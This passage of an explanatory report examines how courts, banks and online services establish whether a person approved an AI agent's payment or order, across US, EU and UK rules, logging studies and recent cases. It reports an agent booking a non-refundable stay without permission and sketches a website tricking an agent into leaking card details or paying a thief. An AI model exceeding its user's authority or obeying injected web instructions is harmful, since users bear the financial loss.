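The chair order could lead to two disputes. The firm might ask its bank to return the €5,800, and the supplier might sue the firm for the price. The bank would decide under payment law and the court under contract law, so the firm could get its money back and still owe it to the supplier.

Payment rules and contract law don't generally require cryptographic proof that Mara approved the order. In an ordinary civil case, a judge decides which account is more likely to be true. The judge can consider logs, emails and Mara's testimony, and can order the firm to hand over its records. But the rules differ in which facts matter, and one of them can bind a customer to a payment that nobody approved.

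### US business transfers: bound by the procedure

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states adopt with small differences, covers most bank transfers by businesses. Suppose Mara's firm banked in Minnesota and its agent paid the supplier by wire. Under section 4A-202, in the Minnesota Legislature's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, the payment binds the firm if the firm authorised it or must answer for it under the law of agency, which makes people responsible for those who act for them.

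The payment can also bind the firm "whether or not authorized" if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank proves that it followed the procedure, acted in good faith and obeyed any recorded restriction from the firm. A judge decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable by considering the size and frequency of the firm's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The procedure can include codes, biometrics and encryption, but section 4A-202 does not require any of them.

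A firm that turns down a safer payment procedure may have to bear the loss if a payment is fraudulent. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves had used an employee's stolen login to send $440,000 of Choice Escrow's money to Cyprus. The firm had declined "dual control", in which a second person approves each payment, and a US appeals court ruled that it had to bear the loss. A firm that rejects its bank's offer to have a person approve each of its AI agent's payments would be taking a similar risk.

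Even if the bank has proved all this, the firm can still recover the money under the Minnesota Legislature's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders* if it proves that no one in three groups caused the payment, directly or indirectly. The groups are people the firm had ever entrusted with payment duties, people who gained access to its transmitting systems, and people who obtained the means of breaching the procedure from a source it controlled. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, in a version effective from 3 June 2026, applies the last condition regardless of fault and expressly includes computer software among those means.

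A firm with an AI agent would find this hard to prove. If the agent misread Mara's instruction, she had still set it to work. If a criminal copied the bank login from the agent's files, the login came from a source the firm controlled.

When the firm succeeds, section 4A-204 makes the bank refund the payment with interest. A customer that takes too long to report the problem can lose the interest, and under section 4A-505 it loses the whole claim if it hasn't objected within a year of the bank's notice.

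Mara's limits matter under Article 4A only if the bank receives them, so a limit that she typed only to the agent would not bind the bank. A recorded instruction to refuse payments above €6,000, or payments to new payees, would bind the bank if it had a reasonable chance to act on it.

### US consumer transfers: who had the card details

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card purchases, so it would not protect Mara's firm. Suppose instead that she wants one chair for her home and gives the agent her debit card details.

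If she disputes the payment, the bank has to prove that it was authorised, or that the conditions for charging her have been met. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the bank can charge her for an unauthorised payment only if it gave her certain disclosures and she had accepted the card. If the card was lost or stolen, she is liable for at most $50 if she reports it within two business days of finding out, and usually at most $500 after that. Her liability can be higher if a fraudulent payment appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days.

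These caps apply only to an "unauthorized" transfer. The definition, reprinted in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, covers a transfer that someone else made without actual authority and that did not benefit the consumer. It excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave the "access device", until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Access devices include cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer, according to *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* from the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), so a login stored with an agent would probably count.

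Under the bureau's commentary, a consumer is also fully liable when a family member or co-worker who has her card exceeds the authority she gave, until she notifies the bank. By analogy, Mara would have to pay if the agent bought ten chairs instead of one. The analogy isn't exact, because a "person" under Regulation E is a human or an organisation. But the bank could argue that she gave her details to the agent's vendor, or that the agent was her tool and she made the payment herself, and she would bear the loss under either argument.

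The result is different if a criminal tricked the consumer into handing over access. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a law firm, notes that the plain wording could exclude such a consumer, but that the official interpretation rejects this reading. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), the consumer has not furnished an access device.

The rules are less clear when the criminal tricks the agent. If a malicious website gets the agent to reveal Mara's card number and a thief then uses it, the transfer looks unauthorised, because she never gave the thief her card. If the same website persuades the agent to pay the thief, the bank could argue that the agent exceeded its authority. The agent's logs might be the only evidence of which happened.

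### EU payments: a record of use is not enough

*Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), known as PSD2, sets out current EU law on payments. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, its *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* requires the provider to prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and free of technical faults.

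A payment provider's record that someone used a payment instrument, such as a card, is not necessarily sufficient to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The EU has had this rule since *Article 59 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* (2007). The word "necessarily" leaves a court free to find the record sufficient in a particular case.

If the payment was unauthorised, the provider normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 after a loss or theft, and the full amount if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Giving an agent her banking password could count as gross negligence. Biometric Update reports that NIST has already noticed people oversharing credentials with their agents. PSD2 also lets business customers agree to give up some of these protections, including Article 72, so Mara's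 firm should check its contract with the bank.

### A code for the amount and the payee

PSD2 requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, using two independent factors such as a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments, Article 97 and the technical standards under it also require an authentication code specific to the amount and the payee. The payer must be shown both, and changing either invalidates the code.

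If Mara approved €5,800 to the supplier on her phone on Wednesday, the code would be good evidence that she approved the payment. It would be weaker evidence about the order, because the same code would match an order for 20 chairs at €290 each. An AP2 mandate for the final order also covers the quantity.

On Monday there was no payee or exact amount, so the bank could not have created this code. An agent that pays on its own on Wednesday therefore needs an exemption. There is one for companies that use dedicated corporate payment systems, if regulators are satisfied that those systems are as secure.

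Shops also charge absent customers for subscriptions and similar purchases, through what the industry calls merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) argues that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request will not qualify as one under the EU's next payment rules. A payment under a standing mandate from the customer directly to the merchant still could. That wouldn't help Mara, because on Monday she had no merchant to give a mandate to.

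*Agentic Payments* (2026), from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes highly autonomous agents that start payments within a mandate without new human authorisation. It lists unclear liability among the risks but says such payments still have a small market share.

### The next EU regulation asks for proof of authorisation

The Payment Services Regulation (PSR), the successor to PSD2's conduct rules, changes what the provider must prove. In the April agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026), Article 55 requires proof that the payment was "authorised", where PSD2 uses "authenticated". Strong customer authentication is not necessarily enough to prove this. Before concluding that the customer approved the payment, the provider must also ask her what happened, and it cannot treat her silence alone as an admission.

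This is the closest any payment rule comes to requiring what engineers call proof of authorisation. A bank would need evidence of Mara's consent, such as a signed mandate. But the PSR doesn't require a mandate, and lets the customer and the provider agree on how she gives consent.

The bank may also be unable to see the evidence in advance. Payment initiation services are licensed companies that instruct a bank to pay on a customer's behalf, and Article 49 forbids the bank to verify the consent that the customer gave them. If the agent's vendor ran one of these services, the bank would have to refund an unauthorised payment first and then claim the money from the vendor. The vendor would have to prove that the payment was authorised within its part of the process, so it would have the best reason to keep mandates.

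Article 51 will solve part of the chair problem without a mandate. Providers will have to offer customers spending limits, per payment or for a set period, and refuse any credit transfer that would exceed them. A limit of €6,000 a week at the firm's bank would stop the agent from paying for 40 chairs from each of two suppliers.

The PSR is not yet law. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October and that Parliament's economic committee has approved the package. The full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December. If the EU publishes the PSR between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main refund rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. The numbers of the articles cited above appear to be one higher in the October text.

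The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework that covers agent identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

| Rules | What the bank must prove | Who bears the loss if nobody approved |
|---|---|---|
| UCC Article 4A | The customer is bound by the payment, or the bank followed a reasonable agreed procedure in good faith | The customer, if the bank followed the procedure and the customer can't show that the cause lay outside its own people and systems; otherwise the bank |
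| Regulation E | The consumer authorised the payment, or the conditions for charging her are met | Mostly the bank, but the consumer if she gave the payer access |
| PSD2 | The payment was authenticated, recorded and free of faults, with more evidence if its record of use is not enough | Mostly the bank, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
| PSR, not yet in force | The customer authorised the payment | Mostly the bank, with similar exceptions |

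### Card disputes

Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told a conference panel that US legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations, according to Biometric Update. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50 and places the burden of proof on the card issuer.

That protection may not cover an agent that overspends, because a charge is unauthorised only if whoever made it lacked actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express*, an Alabama case from 1978, a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and the court held the cardholder liable. An issuer could cite this case against a customer whose agent ignored a spending limit.

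Card networks also have private rules that determine whether the merchant or the card issuer bears the cost of a disputed charge. Visa and Mastercard do not appear to have published dispute rules specifically for agent purchases. American Express has gone furthest by promising to cover some agent errors. PYMNTS notes that merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a customer approved. EMVCo's planned system for retrieving a customer's approved intent would help with that evidence, but it would not determine who wins a dispute.

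In the meantime the ordinary rules apply, and some of them work badly for purchases made by agents. Under a Visa rule from 2023, a merchant can answer certain fraud claims by showing two earlier undisputed purchases with matching details, which must include the internet address or the device. If an agent runs in its vendor's data centre, the address or device could be the same for thousands of customers. The chair supplier couldn't use this rule in any case, because it has no earlier purchases to show.

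A merchant is often better protected if it uses 3-D Secure, the system behind the approval requests that banks send during online card purchases. If the card issuer authenticated the cardholder, it usually bears the loss from a fraud claim. The merchant then doesn't have to prove that Mara approved the chairs. 3-D Secure does not protect the merchant against a complaint that the chairs were defective or never arrived.

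### Contracts that no person reviewed

The supplier can also sue for the price outside the card system. Every US state except New York has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Under the Act, a program that acts without a person's review is an "electronic agent".

Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The firm can't get out of the chair order just because nobody looked at it on Wednesday. A contract can therefore be binding without the explicit consent to the exact price and supplier that Chen and colleagues want as execution-layer evidence.

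The supplier still has to connect the order to the firm. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The official comment counts acts by the person's electronic agent, which it describes as a tool. The supplier can show that the act was the firm's "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure worked. A digital signature would help, and so would an email in which Mara discusses the delivery date.

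US law also requires a signed record for most sales of goods worth $500 or more. Under UETA, any electronic process that someone adopts with the intent to sign can count as a signature. A written confirmation from the supplier can also satisfy the requirement if the firm did not object within ten days. The supplier would still have to prove that there was an agreement.

No court appears to have published a ruling in 2025 or 2026 on whether a user approved an AI agent's transaction. The closest precedents involve simpler programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that, after a fault, two companies' software had made at about 250 times the market rate. The court upheld the contracts. To decide whether one side had exploited a mistake, it looked at what the programmer knew, because the program had done exactly what he programmed it to do. A judge could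 not apply that reasoning as easily to a language model, because its developer may not have foreseen what it would do.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, deals more directly with actions the user did not expect. It attributes a system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed, and otherwise to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. An order for 40 chairs at a normal price would bind a firm with 30 employees, but an order for 4,000 might not. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

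### Mara's authority to bind the firm

Even if the supplier proves that Mara's software sent the order, the firm could argue that she had no authority to buy chairs. The supplier could answer that she had actual authority, meaning that the firm had permitted her to place such orders. If she did not, apparent authority may still bind the firm.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, recognises apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that someone can act for a principal and the belief is traceable to the principal's own conduct. Neither Mara nor her software can create this authority by claiming to have it, but the firm can create it by giving her the job of buyer or an account with ordering rights on the trading network. The firm then couldn't rely on a private €5,000 spending limit against a supplier that had no way of knowing about it.

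The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. So the question is what the firm's conduct suggested about Mara. On Wednesday the supplier saw only an account number and the name of the software, so it would have to rely on the firm's membership of the network and the rights the firm had given that account. If the supplier learns during the dispute that Mara is a senior buyer, that may prove actual authority, but it can't show what the supplier believed when it accepted the order.

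### What a qualified signature adds

Under the eIDAS regulation, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU. Such a signature requires a certificate from a supervised provider that has verified the signer's identity, and a certified device or service that protects the private key. A court can't reject a simpler electronic signature solely because it is electronic or not qualified, but the party relying on it may have to prove more.

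The practical benefit of a qualified signature depends partly on national law. German courts treat a statement with a valid qualified signature as genuine unless the other side shows facts that raise serious doubt that the key holder made it. If Mara had signed her limits this way, she could not dispute them just by saying "that may not have been me."

Only a human can be the signatory, so the purchasing agent could not make its own qualified signature on Wednesday. A company can instead use an electronic seal. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the document came from the company and has not changed since, but it doesn't identify the person who approved the document. National law, not eIDAS, determines whether Mara may bind her firm.

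### Can rules about losses replace proof?

There is an argument from payment law against building any of this evidence. Society needs to know who pays when an agent goes wrong, and rules can settle that in advance. Article 4A can resolve a dispute without anyone finding out who approved the payment. A consumer whose card is stolen gets a refund without proving who used it, and the banks spread the cost across all their customers. A rule can also put the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to improve its security.

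The argument is convincing for small purchases. Meta says purchases through its Muse agent averaged over $200 (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). Investigating who approved a purchase of that size would usually cost more than the purchase. A card company may spend less by refunding some customers who did approve the order than by examining every claim.

But the loss rules depend on facts about approval. Regulation E requires the bank to find out whether the consumer gave the payer access, and whether she later withdrew it. The PSR requires evidence of consent. Even under Article 4A, the firm must prove who did not cause the payment. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes a related point about liability in general, arguing that the law must connect an AI's action to a human principal before it can hold that person accountable. The paper focuses more on identification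 than approval, but a rule that makes the principal pay works only if someone can identify the principal.

Loss rules also cover only losses that someone can refund. If an agent deletes a patient's allergy from a medical record, a refund cannot correct the record, and the hospital needs to know who approved the change. The case for universal portable proof is therefore weak for consumer payments, but stronger for large business orders and for actions outside payments.

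### The chair dispute, with the log and with a mandate

Suppose the law of a state that has adopted UETA governs the chair contract, the firm has refused delivery, and the supplier sues for its losses. The supplier has to show that it more likely than not had a contract with the firm.

If the supplier has only its log, the outcome depends on what the firm denies. If the firm admits that its agent sent the order but says that nobody approved it, the supplier should win, because Section 14 doesn't require anyone to have reviewed the order, and buying furniture is the kind of thing a buyer does. If the firm says that the order did not come from its agent, and has some evidence for that, the supplier should probably lose. The court can admit the log as a routine business record, but the log is the supplier's own record, and nothing else links the order to the firm.

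In a real case, the court could look beyond the log and order the firm to produce Mara's messages to the agent. Monday's request for up to 40 chairs at no more than €6,000 would be close to decisive. If the firm had deleted the messages after the dispute began, the judge might assume that they supported the supplier. However, a lawsuit could easily cost more than the €5,800 at stake.

With a mandate, the supplier should win whichever denial the firm makes. Mara's key signed the limits, the agent's key signed an order within them, and section 9 allows the supplier to use that procedure to show whose act the order was. To win, the firm would need real evidence that someone had misused a key, or that Mara had no authority and the supplier should have realised it. Few firms would go to court over €5,800 if they needed such evidence, so the mandate's main benefit may be that the dispute settles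 early.

The mandate could also make the supplier lose a case it might have won without one. If the agent had ordered 400 chairs, a supplier with only the log and an admission that the agent was the firm's could argue that the firm is bound by its own tool's order. But a supplier that had received a mandate with a limit of 40 could not reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to buy 400.

The price limit might work differently, because AP2 sends it to the wallet, not the supplier. If the supplier accepted an order for €7,000 before taking payment, the wallet would block the payment, but the firm might still owe the money.

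## What today's records show auditors, investigators and online services

In the chair dispute, a court could fill gaps in the supplier's log by ordering the firm to produce Mara's messages, if they still exist. Relying on the token's issuer also works only if issuers and agent operators keep informative records and can find them months later. If they do, mandates and signed capabilities may not be worth the extra work.

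### How agents log in to MCP servers

A server's log usually can't identify a caller more precisely than the server's login does. Outsiders can test the login without seeing the log, as researchers did in 2026 for servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

The largest of these studies is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible servers, then sent each one an opening MCP message, and 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. The last column of the table adds what each kind of login could leave in a log.

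| Login | Servers | Share | What the log could say about the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% | A network address, and whatever name the software gives itself |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% | Which key the caller used |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% | The account and the client software |

On about seven in ten servers, the login could not identify an account holder unless the operator had given each person a separate key. Each server counts equally in these figures, however much it is used, so a hobby project counts as much as a bank's server. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database that let anyone query more than 5,000 records.

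Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 let client software register itself, so the client name in the log may not identify anyone. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of these and found at least one security flaw in every one. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over an account, in which case the victim would appear in the log as the caller. The 119 are not a fair sample, because the researchers had to leave out 316 servers whose strict enterprise access controls prevented testing, and those probably belong to the more careful operators.

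Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports that 91.8% of the 414 servers he tested in July 2026 had no OAuth, compared with just under 70% in the larger study. The two studies used different methods to find servers, and a server without OAuth may still require a key.

Padilla's figure for how quickly servers disappear may matter more to an investigator. Of the 464 servers he confirmed in one round of measurement, 41.6% were gone three days later. If Mara's agent had reached the supplier through one of the missing servers, the server's log might have disappeared too, long before the firm denied the order.

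Hosting companies could quickly get more servers to require a login. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that no server hosted by the company Smithery admitted callers without a login, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. The 35% seems to be seven servers out of about 20, so it is a rough estimate. The explanation is more convincing than the number, because Smithery puts one OAuth gateway in front of every server it hosts, which gives developers a login automatically.

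These studies measured logins. Even a server with a good login may keep no log, or delete it after a week.

### What security staff report about tracing agents

Surveys can cover activity inside companies that a scan cannot reach. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of IT and security staff said they could not distinguish what an AI had done from what a human had done. Trevor Butterworth of Indicio, which sells digital credentials, cited the figure in a webinar on 20 November. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports it without the survey's sample, sponsor or wording.

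Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs, surveyed more than 1,600 technical leaders. According to Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?*, 46% still used shared API keys to authenticate agents, and 88% reported a confirmed or suspected security incident involving an agent in the past year.

The answer about shared keys is probably the most reliable of the three, because technical staff tend to know which credentials they hand out. It is also the most relevant, because if Mara's firm gave six agents the same key, the supplier's log could not show which of them ordered the chairs or who had instructed that agent.

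The 88% is harder to interpret because it combines confirmed incidents with suspected ones. A company with poor logs may suspect more incidents because it can't rule them out, or fewer because it never notices them. Gravitee and Indicio also sell products to companies that worry about these figures.

Staff who say they can trace an agent's actions may never have tried. An auditor could get better evidence by picking 20 of the agent's actions from the last quarter and asking the firm to name who approved each one and show a record of the approval. At Mara's firm, the chair order would be a good one to pick.

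### The theft of Drift's tokens

The best evidence in favour of ordinary logs comes from a theft in August 2025. The software company Salesloft owns Drift, a chat assistant for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts.

According to Salesloft, an intruder had access to its GitHub account, where it kept source code, between March and June. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. Google's threat researchers reported that the intruder used the tokens to copy data out of Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google estimated that this may have affected more than 700 organisations.

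The tokens were legitimate. Salesforce had issued them, an administrator at each customer had consented to the connection, and the permissions covered reading records. Like the chair supplier's token, they were bearer tokens, so the intruder could pass Salesforce's access check by presenting them.

Salesforce's logs attributed the requests to the Drift connection, which was accurate about the token and wrong about who was using it. But they also contained details that investigators could compare with Drift's normal behaviour:

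- **Origin.** Some requests came from Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and others from rented cloud servers.
- **Software.** The requests carried the names of general-purpose Python tools and of programs that Drift's integration did not normally use.
- **Queries.** The intruder counted the records in several tables and then exported whole sets of them. Google concluded that the main aim was to find passwords and access keys in the text.
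- **Concealment.** The intruder deleted the export jobs afterwards, but could not delete the logs.

Google published the network addresses and software names so that other customers could search their own logs for them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reconstructed its own breach almost minute by minute from the logs that remained. The intruder first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days exploring. On 17 August the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text.

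Without a signed mandate, companies still learned what they had lost and which credentials to replace, so investigators can work without portable proof. The companies could rely on the logs because Salesforce kept them out of the intruder's reach and had no obvious reason to invent a theft from its own customers.

The investigators had two advantages that the chair supplier lacks. First, Drift's integration made much the same requests every day, so the intruder's requests stood out. An AI agent that buys chairs on Wednesday and books a hotel on Thursday has a much less regular pattern. Second, the intruder's methods made the logs easier to interpret. This would have been harder if the intruder had worked from Drift's own servers and copied only a little at a time.

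Second, nobody claimed to have approved the exports, so investigators only had to show that the caller was not Drift. In the chair dispute, the usual agent placed an ordinary order with its own token, so there may be nothing unusual to find. There is no record of what Mara asked for, and a better description of the caller would not provide one.

The theft also shows why it helps to limit where a token works. Okta, an identity company, reported that the intruder tried to access its Salesforce account with a stolen token and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Binding tokens to a key, as DPoP does, would have helped only if the intruder had not also found the keys in Drift's systems.

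### The shopper's permission and Amazon's

Before any dispute arises, an online service has to decide whether to let agents in. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the agent had the shopper's permission but not Amazon's.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop for users. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay out of customers' accounts. Amazon alleged that Comet did neither and that Amazon could not distinguish the assistant's activity from a person's, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

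Comet's design makes Amazon's difficulty easy to believe. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the steps, based on the appeals court's opinion:

1. The user asks the assistant to find a product.
2. The browser on the user's own computer requests the page from Amazon.
3. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions about where to go next, and the browser follows them.

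Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's own computer and account. Its log could correctly identify the customer without showing that an assistant chose the product. Perplexity would hold any record of the screenshots and instructions.

In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon an injunction barring Perplexity's shopping assistant, Comet, from customers' Amazon accounts. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet enters "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She read the anti-hacking laws as requiring more than the customer's permission.

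The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August. It reasoned that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission, and that the assistant is a tool with which the user accesses Amazon. In the court's view, Perplexity does not access Amazon itself, because it only receives screenshots and sends instructions. The court was also concerned that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

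The decision fits the view in contract law that a program is its user's tool, but it doesn't help prove that a user approved a purchase. The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" and the facts before it, and in a footnote left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on the case alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead, since they are the ones who enter the site.

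The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September to reinstate the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026).

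In the latest ruling, the judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint but allowed its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 1 December 2026). Amazon still has to prove those claims. The August decision depended on evidence that the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon, so a version of the assistant that worked differently could lead to a different result.

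Amazon has also acted without going to court. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta says Muse cannot see passwords because it uses them from secure storage.

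### Airlines that block agents and airlines that admit them

On 11 November, United Airlines banned outside agents from its website and app unless they have its written permission. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that the terms cover an agent "even if a person supervises or approves" what it does. A traveller who signed a mandate for one specific flight at one price would still break those terms by letting an agent book it there without United's permission.

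United's reasons only partly concern approval. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that the airline cited exposed login details, unintended purchases and federal rules, such as the requirement that passengers confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned items. A mandate could reduce unintended purchases, but it would not address another objection from United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, who said at an event in Chicago that he did not want "another middleman".

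United also has to recognise the AI agents' bookings it has banned. Its contract allows it to cancel them without notice, but it has not explained how it will detect those that come through other companies, according to news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* relays a report that United has found relatively few bookings by agents so far. Either few travellers use agents, or United is mistaking agents' bookings for ones that travellers made themselves.

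If United mistook a traveller's own purchase for an agent's and cancelled her ticket, she would have to show that no agent was involved, and she would probably have no record to prove it.

Delta, by contrast, lets agents book through a customer's authenticated account and holds the customer responsible for supervising them, so it doesn't have to investigate who approved each booking. Some payment rules similarly determine who pays without requiring anyone to establish who approved the transaction.

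The customer bears the loss. In an example from the Indicio webinar, Sarah gives an assistant her frequent-flyer login so that it can watch fares, and one night it redeems 120,000 of her miles. Her husband may have mentioned a trip to it, or an intruder may have taken over the account, but the airline's records show only that the miles are gone. Under a rule like Delta's, Sarah would need the assistant's records to find out what happened, and its maker may have reasons not to volunteer them.

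Meta employees testing Muse complained that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission, according to a Reuters report relayed by Biometric Update. Meta called this and other problems "isolated incidents". The booking could have looked to Airbnb like any other from a valid account.

A service could also admit only agents that it recognises, but it would have to check more than an agent's name. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, found that about 80% of the websites it tested let in agents with false identities. A signature from a registered key, as in Visa's protocol, would make that kind of impersonation much harder, but Airbnb still could not have used it to tell whether the guest wanted the booking.

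Blocking agents makes sense where a mistake would be hard to reverse and the service can't check that the customer approved the action. For ordinary purchases, blocking turns away willing customers, and it is better to require customers to approve the final order where the service can do so. Southwest uses a simple version of this approach, letting travellers search for its flights in ChatGPT but having them complete the purchase themselves on its website.

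### What the EU AI Act requires in a log

The EU AI Act is the most important AI logging law for auditors in Europe. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it operates.

The duty depends on what a system is for, not on how much autonomy it has. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and assessing a person's creditworthiness, so these rules would usually cover an agent that rejected applicants for Mara's job. They would not cover her own agent, because buying furniture is not on the list.

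The EU has postponed the logging duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short for a dispute about who authorised an action. For example, under Article 4A of the US Uniform Commercial Code, a firm can have a year to object to a bank transfer.

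The Act comes closest to requiring a record of who approved something in its rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. Two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Even there, the Act does not require those people to sign anything, nor does it require a log that an outsider can verify without trusting its keeper. Authorities can demand access to the logs, which suits a regulator with the power to inspect the company. The Act gives no such power to an arbitrator or a supplier.

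A recent report by the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, describes records that are closer to what an auditor needs. According to Biometric Update's summary, the record of each grant of authority should state who the agent acts for, who granted the authority, which agent received it, what the agent may do and within what limits. It should also state how long the grant lasts, whether it is still in force and whether the agent may pass it on. For the chairs, that would mean recording Mara's instruction and her €6,000 limit on Monday.

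An auditor can get some of the benefit of portable proof by comparing ordinary records kept by different companies. For Mara's chair order, the auditor could compare the trading network's record of her consent, the agent vendor's record of her conversation with the agent, and the supplier's order log. If the times, account and order matched in all three, a forger would have had to deceive three companies or persuade them to collude. That is strong evidence for most audits, even though each record is only an assertion by the company that keeps it. But the AI Act would not require any of the three companies to keep its record of the order.

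## How proof is lost when agents delegate to other agents

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent, perhaps one run by a different company. Suppose Mara's purchasing agent finds the chairs on Wednesday and then has another vendor's ordering agent place the order. The supplier now has to trace the ordering agent's request back to Mara's decision through a purchasing agent it never dealt with. Surapani and colleagues call the usual failure the transitive delegation problem, in which the final request is authentic but its link to what the person originally authorised is lost.

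### "Says" and "speaks for"

In 1992, Butler Lampson, Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows and Edward Wobber worked out what a chain of delegation has to establish. Their theory of authentication uses two relations. "A says s" means that A has made the statement s, directly or through someone with the power to make it for A. "A speaks for B" means that whenever A says something, B counts as having said it too. Only B can give A this power. Mara's agent therefore speaks for her if she says it does, but the agent's own claim to speak for her doesn't establish that it does.

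To trace the order to Mara, an arbitrator needs three statements:

1. Mara says that the purchasing agent speaks for Mara.
2. The purchasing agent says that the ordering agent speaks for the purchasing agent.
3. The ordering agent says "40 chairs for €5,800".

The ordering agent speaks for the purchasing agent, so the purchasing agent counts as having placed the order. The purchasing agent speaks for Mara, so Mara counts as having placed it too. If any of these statements is missing, the argument fails. The arbitrator sees only keys, not people or programs, so someone trustworthy also has to say which key speaks for Mara and which speaks for each agent.

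Letting the ordering agent "speak for" Mara is too broad for buying chairs, because the agent could also resign from her job on her behalf. The 1992 theory narrows this with roles, so Mara can delegate only what she may do as a buyer. Capability designs use attenuation for the same purpose. The theory also has a form of delegation that names both parties, as in "the agent for Mara". Mara must state that she delegates and the agent must state that it accepts, so nobody can make an agent answerable for work it never accepted.

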